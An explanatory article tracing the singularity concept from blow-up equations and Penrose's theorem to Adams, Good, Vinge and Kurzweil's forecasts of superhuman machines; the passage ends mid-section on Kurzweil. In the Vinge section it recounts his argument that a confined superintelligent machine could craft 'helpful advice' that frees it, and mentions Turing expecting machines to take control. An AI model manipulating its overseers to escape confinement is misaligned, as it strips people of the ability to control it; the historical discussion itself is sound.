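# The technological singularity: the mathematics and physics behind the word, and its use for superintelligence and economic growth

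## What is a singularity in mathematics and physics?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation is undefined or stops behaving well, often because some quantity grows without limit near that point. Physicists use the word for the same kind of failure in the equations of a physical theory. The best-known case is the breakdown of space and time inside a black hole in general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Writers about the human future later borrowed the word for a predicted break in history. They also borrowed two ideas associated with it, growth that passes every limit by a certain date and a boundary beyond which nobody can predict. These ideas come from different parts of mathematics and physics, and a singularity in the strict sense need not involve either.

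### Points where a function breaks down

The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, where it has no value because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. As x shrinks towards zero from the positive side, the function grows without limit, equalling 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at 0.01 and 1,000 at 0.001. From the negative side, it falls without limit. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value of x, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 unchanged, equals 0 at x = 0, but mathematicians still count that point as a singularity because the graph has a sharp corner there and so no definite slope.

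Complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, classifies such points more finely. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and one can picture it as a point on a plane, a steps across and b steps up. One can therefore approach a singularity from every direction, not just from left and right. If a function is smooth everywhere around a point except at the point itself, the type of singularity depends on how the function behaves as its input approaches that point.

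If the function approaches one finite value from all directions, the singularity is *removable*. The function sin(z)/z is undefined at z = 0, where it gives 0/0, but it is 0.9983 at z = 0.1 and 0.99998 at z = 0.01, and it tends to 1 however z approaches zero. Defining its value at zero as 1 removes the singularity. If the function's size instead grows without limit from all directions, the point is a *pole*. Both 1/z and 1/z² have a pole at zero. Poles are relatively well behaved because the function's reciprocal passes smoothly through zero there.

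Everything else is an *essential singularity*. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, where e is the number 2.718... As z approaches 0 through the positive numbers, the function grows without bound, and at z = 0.1 it is already about 22,000. Through the negative numbers it shrinks towards 0, and at z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. Along the line of real multiples of i, its size stays at exactly 1 while its value moves around a circle faster and faster. The function therefore has no limit at 0, finite or infinite. By the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, a nineteenth-century result, a function's values in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, come arbitrarily close to every complex number. This can be checked by hand for e^(1/z), which equals exactly 5 at infinitely many points that converge to 0. The same is true of every other value except 0, which the function approaches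 but never reaches.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, "exponential" growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, not simply fast growth as in everyday speech. Such growth never reaches a singularity. Write x for the growing quantity, t for time, and dx/dt for the speed at which x grows. The equation dx/dt = x makes the speed equal to the size, so x grows twice as fast when it is twice as large. Starting from x = 1 at t = 0, the solution is x = e^t, which doubles every 0.69 units of time. By t = 100, x is a 44-digit number, but it is still finite, as it is at every finite time.

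Now let the speed equal the square of the size, dx/dt = x². Doubling x makes it grow four times as fast, so the percentage growth rate rises with x. The equation is easiest to solve using the reciprocal, 1/x. By the chain rule, 1/x changes at the rate −(1/x²) × dx/dt, which equals −1 because dx/dt = x². So 1/x starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero at t = 1. This gives 1/x = 1 − t, and therefore x = 1/(1 − t).

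| Time t | x when dx/dt = x | x when dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no value |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. This kind of growth is called *hyperbolic* because the graph of 1/x is a hyperbola. In complex analysis, the point t = 1 is called a pole.

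The time of the blow-up depends on the starting value. It comes at t = 0.5 if x starts at 2, and at t = 10 if x starts at 0.1. No moment is special in the equation itself. The formula 1/(1 − t) is also no use after the blow-up. At t = 2 it gives −1, which is not a possible later value for a quantity that has been growing from 1.

A quantity x blows up if it passes every finite level before a fixed date. Suppose x grows at a rate f(x) that depends on its size and always stays positive, so that growth never stalls. Growing by a small amount dx takes a time of dx/f(x), so the time to grow from the starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range. If this integral is finite, x blows up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the requirement on the integral the blow-up condition.

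For powers of x the test gives a clean answer. When dx/dt = x^p and x starts at 1, the climb to infinity takes 1/(p − 1) units of time for any p above 1: one unit for p = 2, ten for p = 1.1, a hundred for p = 1.01. At p = 1 it takes for ever. Within this family, then, anything that outpaces every exponential has a singularity, and it is tempting to suppose that this holds generally. It doesn't. Ord's counter-example is dx/dt = x ln x, where ln x is the natural logarithm, the power to which one must raise e to get x. Starting from x = e, the quantity reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and more than 500 million at t = 3. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, and yet the integral of 1/(x ln x) is infinite, so there is no blow-up on any date. (Start at x = 1, where ln x is zero, and nothing moves at all, which is why the test asks for f to stay positive.)

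Squaring the logarithm is enough to make the solution blow up in finite time. With dx/dt = x (ln x)² and the same start, the solution is x = e^(1/(1 − t)), which blows up at t = 1 and grows far faster than the hyperbola 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.9 it has reached 22,000, while the hyperbola has reached 10. Its singularity is essential in the strict sense. The solution of dx/dt = e^x grows much more slowly as it nears its singularity. Starting from x = 0, it also blows up at t = 1, but a billionth of a unit of time before then x has only reached 21. So even if we know that a growth curve has a singularity, we know very little about how high the curve is shortly before it.

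### The two infinities of a black hole

In general relativity, matter curves four-dimensional spacetime, which combines space and time, and the curvature determines how things fall. In 1916 the astrophysicist Karl Schwarzschild worked out the geometry of the empty space around a spherical mass. His solution contains the expression 1 − r_s/r, where r is roughly the distance from the centre and r_s, the Schwarzschild radius, equals 2GM/c². G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the mass and c is the speed of light. For the Sun, r_s is about 3 kilometres. The formula holds only in the empty space outside the Sun, whose actual radius is about 700,000 kilometres, so nothing special happens 3 kilometres from its centre. The formula would apply at that distance if the whole Sun were squeezed into a ball with a radius smaller than r_s.

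One term of Schwarzschild's formula has 1 − r_s/r in the denominator, so at r = r_s it involves division by zero, as 1/x does at x = 0. The formula also has an infinity at r = 0. The infinity at r_s, unlike the one at r = 0, comes from the coordinate system. Longitude fails in a similar way at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet, although the Earth's surface there is like the surface around it.

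Georges Lemaître, one of the founders of Big Bang cosmology, understood this in the early 1930s. *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (Senovilla and Garfinkle, 2014) quotes him calling the infinity at r_s "a fictitious singularity", which arises from insisting on a static description of a situation that is not static. Few others understood this at the time. Einstein argued in 1939 that matter could never become so compact. In the same year, Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated the collapse of a ball of dust and found that nothing unusual happens to it as it falls through r_s. Most physicists understood this only around 1960, when Martin Kruskal and David Finkelstein re-examined the solution in better coordinates, according to *The theory of black hole formation shares the Nobel Prize in Physics* in Physics Today.

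To find out whether an infinity is real, physicists compute a measure of curvature that is the same in all coordinates. For Schwarzschild's geometry, the usual measure is proportional to M²/r⁶. At r = r_s it is finite, and smaller for heavier black holes. At r = 0 it is infinite in any coordinates. The infinity at r_s is therefore a *coordinate singularity*, and the one at the centre is a *curvature singularity*. Some writers call the central one "essential", meaning that a change of coordinates cannot remove it. This use of the term is looser than the one in complex analysis, where M²/r⁶, as a function of r, has a pole rather than an essential singularity.

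The geometry is harmless at r_s, but the surface there is the *event horizon*, the boundary beyond which no signal can reach an outside observer. Someone watching a collapsing star from afar sees it shrink towards r_s and redden without ever reaching it, while someone riding on the star's surface crosses in a finite time and meets no barrier. Inside, r and t exchange roles. The relativity text at LibreTexts explains that a particle staying at constant r inside the horizon would have to travel faster than light, which no material object can do. So r can only decrease, much as time outside can only advance. The singularity of Schwarzschild's black hole is therefore more like a moment in the future of everyone who has crossed the horizon than a point in the middle of a ball.

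### Penrose's theorem

These results depended on perfectly round stars. In a spherical collapse, every particle falls toward the same point, and one might suspect that the slightest irregularity would make the particles miss each other. According to Senovilla and Garfinkle, Einstein and mainstream physicists of the time seem to have dismissed the known singularities either as products of the symmetry or as physically unreachable. In 1965 the British mathematician Roger Penrose proved that singularities do not depend on this symmetry, work for which he shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics.

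Penrose's central idea was the *trapped surface*. If a closed surface, such as a sphere, gives off a flash of light over its whole area at one instant, one wavefront travels inwards and shrinks. Another travels outwards and normally grows, but where gravity is strong enough, it shrinks too. *Of Light and Shadows* (2020) describes observers caught between these two wavefronts as the area of each keeps falling. A surface is trapped if both wavefronts shrink, by however little, so a small dent in the star does not stop the surface from being trapped.

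The theorem makes three assumptions: a trapped surface exists; gravity focuses light rays and never spreads them, which holds for ordinary matter; and spacetime has an infinite *Cauchy surface*, which is an instant of time at which the state of everything fixes the entire past and future. *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship* (2021) explains that the surface is assumed to be infinite because the theorem is meant for black holes, which sit in a space that flattens out far away. From these assumptions, Penrose proved that the path of at least one light ray ends after a finite length and cannot be continued within that spacetime.

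The proof begins with a blow-up. Let x be half the rate at which neighbouring light rays from the trapped surface converge. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (Romero, 2026) gives the equation for this rate, which under Penrose's assumptions implies that x grows at a rate of at least x². This is the hyperbolic equation again, with length along the ray in place of time. Since x starts above zero, it becomes infinite within a finite length.

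Light rays can cross without a singularity, as they do at the focus of a magnifying glass, and they cross even in flat spacetime. The problem arises at the boundary of the region that signals from the trapped surface can reach. A ray runs along this boundary only until it crosses its neighbours, then drops into the interior. If every ray lasted long enough to cross, the boundary would be finite in size and have no edge. But the boundary must also match, point for point, part of an infinite space at a single instant, and any finite part of an infinite space has an edge, as a patch of an endless floor does. To avoid this contradiction, some rays must end before they cross.

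Penrose's theorem shows that a path through spacetime ends, and the argument does not involve density or infinite curvature. Under its influence, relativists came to define singularities by such paths. A singularity cannot be a place in spacetime, because there are no places where the geometry fails, but a path lies entirely within spacetime, so one can ask whether it continues. A traveller on a path that ends would reach its end after a finite time by the traveller's own watch. A path can also end merely because part of spacetime has been left out, just as lines on a sheet of paper stop short when a hole is cut in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains that the usual definition therefore considers only spacetimes that cannot be enlarged, though it finds no strict definition entirely satisfactory.

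Because of this definition, the theorem proves less than its reputation suggests. It does not establish that an event horizon forms. Senovilla and Garfinkle note that mathematicians can prove that curvature grows no faster than the inverse square of the time remaining before the path ends, but not that it grows without limit. *Penrose's singularity theorem and the Kerr space-time* (2025) examines the geometry of a rotating black hole, which Roy Kerr found in 1963. If one keeps only the part of that spacetime outside an inner boundary, the theorem applies in full, yet curvature stays finite throughout. According to *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), the name "singularity theorem" rests on a presumption that paths generally end for the same reason as in Schwarzschild's solution. That is plausible for real collapsing stars, but Penrose did not prove it.

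### A sign that the theory has left its range

When a theory predicts a singularity, physicists usually conclude that the theory no longer holds under those conditions, not that something in nature is infinite. Fluids provide the least controversial example. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to small parcels of a fluid with internal friction, and the Euler equations do the same without the friction. For a very long time nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying these equations could develop a singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported in September that a Navier–Stokes flow can. In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted further computer-checked proofs, by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster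 and, for Euler, Matei Coiculescu, that solutions to both sets of equations can blow up even when no outside force stirs the fluid. The strategy for Navier–Stokes is to build an approximate flow that keeps reproducing its own pattern at smaller scales and in shorter times, much as each doubling of 1/(1 − t) takes half as long as the last. The next step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to this approximate flow.

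Water consists of molecules, but the equations treat it as a continuous substance. That approximation must fail once the pattern is small enough, so no one expects water to reach infinite speed. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations have "a certain regime of validity". Engineers can still use them within that regime.

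Many physicists read general relativity in the same way. Senovilla and Garfinkle take the singularity theorems as solid evidence that the theory needs corrections, possibly from quantum physics, where gravity becomes extreme. Romero goes further and argues that singularities are not things of any kind, and that the theorem shows only that certain models of spacetime are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records physicists who disagree and see singularities as a promise of phenomena unlike any yet known. The comparison with fluids is imperfect, because molecules were familiar long before the blow-up, while no accepted theory describes what replaces general relativity near the centre of a black hole. The majority view rests partly on a conviction that nature contains no infinities, which is reasonable but does not follow from Penrose's theorem.

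If the reading is right, the equation breaks down some way before the singularity, but it doesn't show how far before. Suppose we model growth as dx/dt = x², when the true law is dx/dt = x² × (1 − x/1,000,000). While x is below 1,000, the growth rates under the two laws differ by less than 0.1%, so few measurements could tell them apart. The first law has a singularity at t = 1, whereas under the second, x shoots up at almost the same time and then levels off just under a million.

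## How did the word come to be used for the arrival of superhuman machines?

The American historian Henry Adams used physics to calculate when human thought would reach its limit, half a century before anyone is known to have applied the word "singularity" to human history. He dated his essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). His calculation did not involve intelligent machines, and he called the coming break a change of phase.

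### Henry Adams and the law of squares

Adams took the idea of phases from Willard Gibbs, a mathematical physicist at Yale who worked out in the 1870s how different states of matter can exist together in equilibrium. Ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. Water stays water as it heats up, until it reaches what Adams called a critical point, where it turns into steam and behaves differently. (Physicists now use "critical point" more narrowly.)

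Adams proposed treating human thought as a substance that passes through phases in the same way. He replaced pressure with the attraction that nature's forces exert on the mind, and temperature with acceleration. As evidence for a change of phase, he cited the rise of modern science. He wrote that nobody doubted that thought changed direction between 1500 and 1700, and that the Church confirmed it by condemning Galileo in 1633. He therefore counted the years from 1600 to 1900 as a Mechanical Phase. It followed a Religious Phase that stretched back to the beginnings of human thought, and it gave way to an Electric Phase because electromagnetism and radium no longer made sense in mechanical terms.

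Adams also needed a rule for how fast thought accelerates. He first compared it with the comet of 1843 falling towards the Sun under gravity, but the comet was too slow. He estimated that society was a thousand times more powerful in 1900 than in 1800, or ten doublings in a century. (If the doublings came at even intervals, this is exponential growth of about 7% a year, which on its own gives no reason to expect a break.) So he turned to what he called the electric law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. If one phase has the value 6, the next two have 36 and 1,296, and the twentieth century has 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million. Adams wrote that on a graph this is equivalent to a straight line to infinity. The inverse-square law of electricity relates force to distance, and does not support the idea that one period of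 history is the square of another.

To date the phases, Adams applied the rule in reverse to their lengths in years, making each the square root of the one before. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, so he gave the Religious Phase before it 300², or 90,000 years. The square root of 300 is about 17.3, which he put at seventeen and a half, so the Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4.2, so an Ethereal Phase, named after the medium that physicists then thought carried light, would last four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

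A basic flaw in this calculation is that the answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months or 3 centuries, and taking square roots of those numbers gives quite different dates.

| Unit used | Electric Phase lasts | Electric Phase ends | Ethereal Phase lasts | Ethereal Phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 1905 | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years (Adams) | 17 years | 1917 | 4 years | 1921 |
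| Centuries | 173 years | 2073 | 132 years | 2205 |

The rule also doesn't lead to a singularity. If we keep taking square roots, the phases last 300, 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and so on. They approach one year but never fall below it, so infinitely many of them would take an infinite time, whereas infinitely many doublings of a hyperbola fit into a finite time. Adams's series ends in 1921 only because he stopped there. He believed that thinking in terms of ether meant thinking in terms of thought itself, and he saw nothing beyond that.

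Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000, the Ethereal Phase would end in about 2025, and he considered the difference from his first date negligible. The later date comes from the same arbitrary choice of unit, however striking it looks now. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. He offered the exercise "merely for the amusement of guessing", and Brooks Adams recalled that his brother Henry loved to startle guests with paradoxes, but also insisted that Henry was intensely serious about his philosophy of history.

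Adams also argued, without relying on the square roots, that people facing a change of phase would be badly placed to guess what came next. He imagined an ape, a hundred thousand years ago, trying to guess its own next phase. Judging by the past, it would have wanted to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, and it could not have wished to become a mathematician. Adams could offer only two very different possibilities. Thought might stop moving for an indefinitely long time, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising to them as the change from water to vapour.

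### What Ulam reported about von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and develop the electronic computer. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

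Ulam devoted a single sentence to this conversation and did not say when or where it took place. He did not put the phrase in quotation marks, although he did so for a remark by von Neumann in the sentence before. The wording may be von Neumann's or Ulam's, or they may have arrived at it together. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, more than ten months after von Neumann's death, and explained that he had written it hastily to meet a deadline. The draft already contained the sentence, which was printed unchanged. The evidence therefore does not support attributing the phrase directly to von Neumann, as some writers do.

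The conversation, as Ulam reported it, was about technology in general. Von Neumann worked on computers, the nervous system and a theory of automata in his last years, so intelligent machines could easily have come up, but Ulam did not mention them in this passage. In the sentence before, Ulam described von Neumann's worry that people might stop caring about abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

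It is also unclear how much mathematics to read into the phrase. Both men knew what an "essential singularity" is in complex analysis, and taken literally, the phrase would have history veering between all possible states, not shooting upwards. But a literal reading needs a function, and Ulam gave none. (The population equation that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, which blows up in 2026, is a separate piece of work.)

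A phrase on the next page of the tribute suggests a looser meaning. Ulam wrote that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use this method to extend a function beyond the region where they know it, and it fails at singularities. Perhaps the singularity was a point past which nobody could extrapolate human history from what had come before. This reading is a guess, but it fits two mathematicians who liked to joke in the language of their subject. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the politics leading up to it were amazingly correct, but that after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come.

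### I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines would bring about the break has a different origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a 1951 talk by the British computing pioneer Alan Turing. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism by which this could happen.

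An early version of the idea appears in Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby for many times the cost, he thought, and that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. In a note, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. So he meant a very large acceleration, not a quantity that becomes infinite on some date.

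He gave the full argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces his note that he completed the first draft in April 1963. The argument takes only a few sentences, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
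2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

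Good's argument, which Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", proves less than he concluded. His definition compares the machine only with people. If people designed the machine, and it designs machines far better than any person can, then it can presumably improve on its own design. That gives one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, and the improvements could easily shrink or slow down. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is better than the last, yet the total gain never reaches two units. Each redesign might also take twice as long as the previous one. Good said nothing about the size of the improvements or the time between them, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, put figures to the process in a 1985 model.

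Good had considered some ways the process might fail. In the 1962 article he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave us with machines that were only "fantastically useful" for tasks such as finding information, but he thought it more likely that there was none. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An associate editor of the volume objected, in brackets at the end, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor added that people might have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

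The condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it is odd, because we could rely on its advice only if it were already on our side. Good nevertheless opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1962 he had proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet, possibly by satellite link, and decide to merge.

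Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His prediction about the design was better. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, although they don't follow the theory of the brain he proposed in the paper. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

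Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good called this the "intelligence explosion", and that only later writers called it the Singularity.

### Vernor Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, applied the word to the arrival of superhuman machines. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if anyone created an intelligence equal to ours, things would very soon be very different. He thought the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be in some sense unknowable.

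The first printed use the dictionary has found is in a short piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity. People could no more see past it than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His example was that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

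Others soon used the word more loosely. In a 1989 story, the American writer Marc Stiegler described the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms us. He credited the idea to Vinge, but his description does not mention superhuman minds.

Vinge's fullest statement was a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways of getting there:

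- engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- people might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent themselves;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called the use of networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans. He suggested that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Since then, AI has advanced much further than any attempt to build a superhuman mind by combining people and computers.

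#### The dates

Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, he gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which every route to it that he described, except the biological one, directly depended.

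Vinge described a workshop of August 1992 at which most participants thought that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. His own range is only slightly narrower. Some participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about twenty years to close the smaller gap and about sixty-six to close the larger one. In the second case, hardware would not match the brain until the late 2050s, and Vinge accepted that the Singularity might then never happen, because hardware progress might level off first if engineers were unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

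In 2003 Vinge annotated the essay and wrote that the dates still seemed reasonable. The annotated version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), also contains what he had come to see as the strongest argument against his prediction, which is that even with enough raw computing power, we might not know how to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software performance, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software, and there would be no runaway.

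#### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

Vinge expected progress to speed up because intelligence had sped it up before. Animals adapt largely by natural selection, which works only by trial in the real world. People can imagine what would happen instead, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would surpass us as we had surpassed the animals. Like Good, he argued that these minds could create still more intelligent ones, even faster, and he was just as vague about the size of each step. He called the process an "exponential runaway", although exponential growth never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense.

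He called it a singularity because prediction fails there, and defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Many physicists read the singularities of general relativity in a similar way, as a sign that the theory no longer applies. His definition does not require any quantity to become infinite.

Part of Vinge's reason was that people would no longer drive progress. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be like ours but faster, and we might get some idea of what it would do by imagining that we had more time to think. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to a human insight. If our position resembles the dog's, thinking harder will not tell us what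 a strongly superhuman mind would do. He could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, much as Adams had offered his ape.

The argument is persuasive about particular inventions and plans, but it hardly shows that we can predict nothing. Vinge himself predicted that the world after the Singularity would have extremely fast communication and minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves. He also claimed to know that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible, because the economic and military advantages of automation were too great for a ban to hold. His evidence that prediction was already failing came mostly from science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty was in writing convincing stories, which is a different task from forecasting.

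Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not its most disturbing consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also didn't believe that we could lock one up and use its advice safely. If the people confining it thought a million times more slowly than it did, he argued, the machine would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

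#### Vinge's predecessors

Vinge quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's argument in the paper. He remarked that von Neumann apparently had ordinary technological progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge considered the superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it we would only get a glut of technical riches that we never properly absorbed. He made the same distinction in the 2001 interview, saying that von Neumann had also expected a situation that nobody could foresee, but for a different reason.

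The word may not have passed directly from von Neumann to Vinge, although people often tell the history that way. In the interview, Vinge brought up the obituary when describing how he looked for precursors for the NASA essay, ten years after the panel at which he first used the term. He did not say whether he already knew Ulam's sentence in 1982, and a mathematician with an interest in black holes could have arrived at the word without it. Adams seems to have played no part. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version of the essay published in *Whole Earth Review*, lists Ulam and Good among its sources but not Adams.

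#### The forecast in December 2026

The thirty years Vinge allowed in his abstract ended in March 2023, but the latest date he gave, 2030, is still four years away. Nobody built a superhuman intelligence before 2005, the earliest date he gave. AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, including the Navier–Stokes problem, and several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the Singularity had begun. Vinge's forecast has therefore held up far better than Good's, though a twenty-five-year range is also much easier to get right than a single date.

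Whether the event has already happened depends partly on what counts as "greater than human" and partly on how sudden the change is. Machines now surpass the best people in some kinds of intellectual work, but none yet does so in all kinds, as Good's definition requires. In his notes of 2003, Vinge contrasted a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, with a "soft takeoff", which lasts for decades or more than a century. A hard takeoff would have an obvious date and has not occurred, but a soft one could already have started and still be far from finished at the end of 2030.

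## What do people mean by "the Singularity" now?

People who say that the Singularity is near, or has begun, often mean different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American theorist of AI and its risks, sorted these meanings into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder one (Yudkowsky 2007).

| School | Core claim | Bolder claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
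| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | To predict a superhuman mind you must be as intelligent as it is, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

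Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the bolder claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 must assume that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up chip design.

Even among the core claims, one can be true while another is false. Change can accelerate without an intelligence explosion, as it did for most of the twentieth century, when computing became cheaper at a rising rate although no machine was smarter than its engineers. Engineers might also build a superhuman mind whose actions are very hard to predict, but if neither they nor it could build a better one, there would be no intelligence explosion.

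A core claim can also be true when the bolder one is false. Yudkowsky's example for the event horizon was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you had to play as well as it did, but a beginner who could not guess any of its moves could still predict that it would win. For the intelligence explosion, the bolder claim depends on how many further improvements each one sets off on average. If the number is 0.9, the feedback is real, but a first improvement leads to a total of only ten, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred.

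### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the Singularity famous, and his version is the most detailed case for accelerating change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives two reasons why progress speeds up. First, people use the best methods of one stage to create the next. Second, they put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. Any method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil held that a new one then takes over.

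His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought at different times in the twentieth century. Mechanical calculators gave way to electrical relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and speed per dollar kept rising through each change. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected that engineers would run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, and that a sixth technology would then continue the trend.

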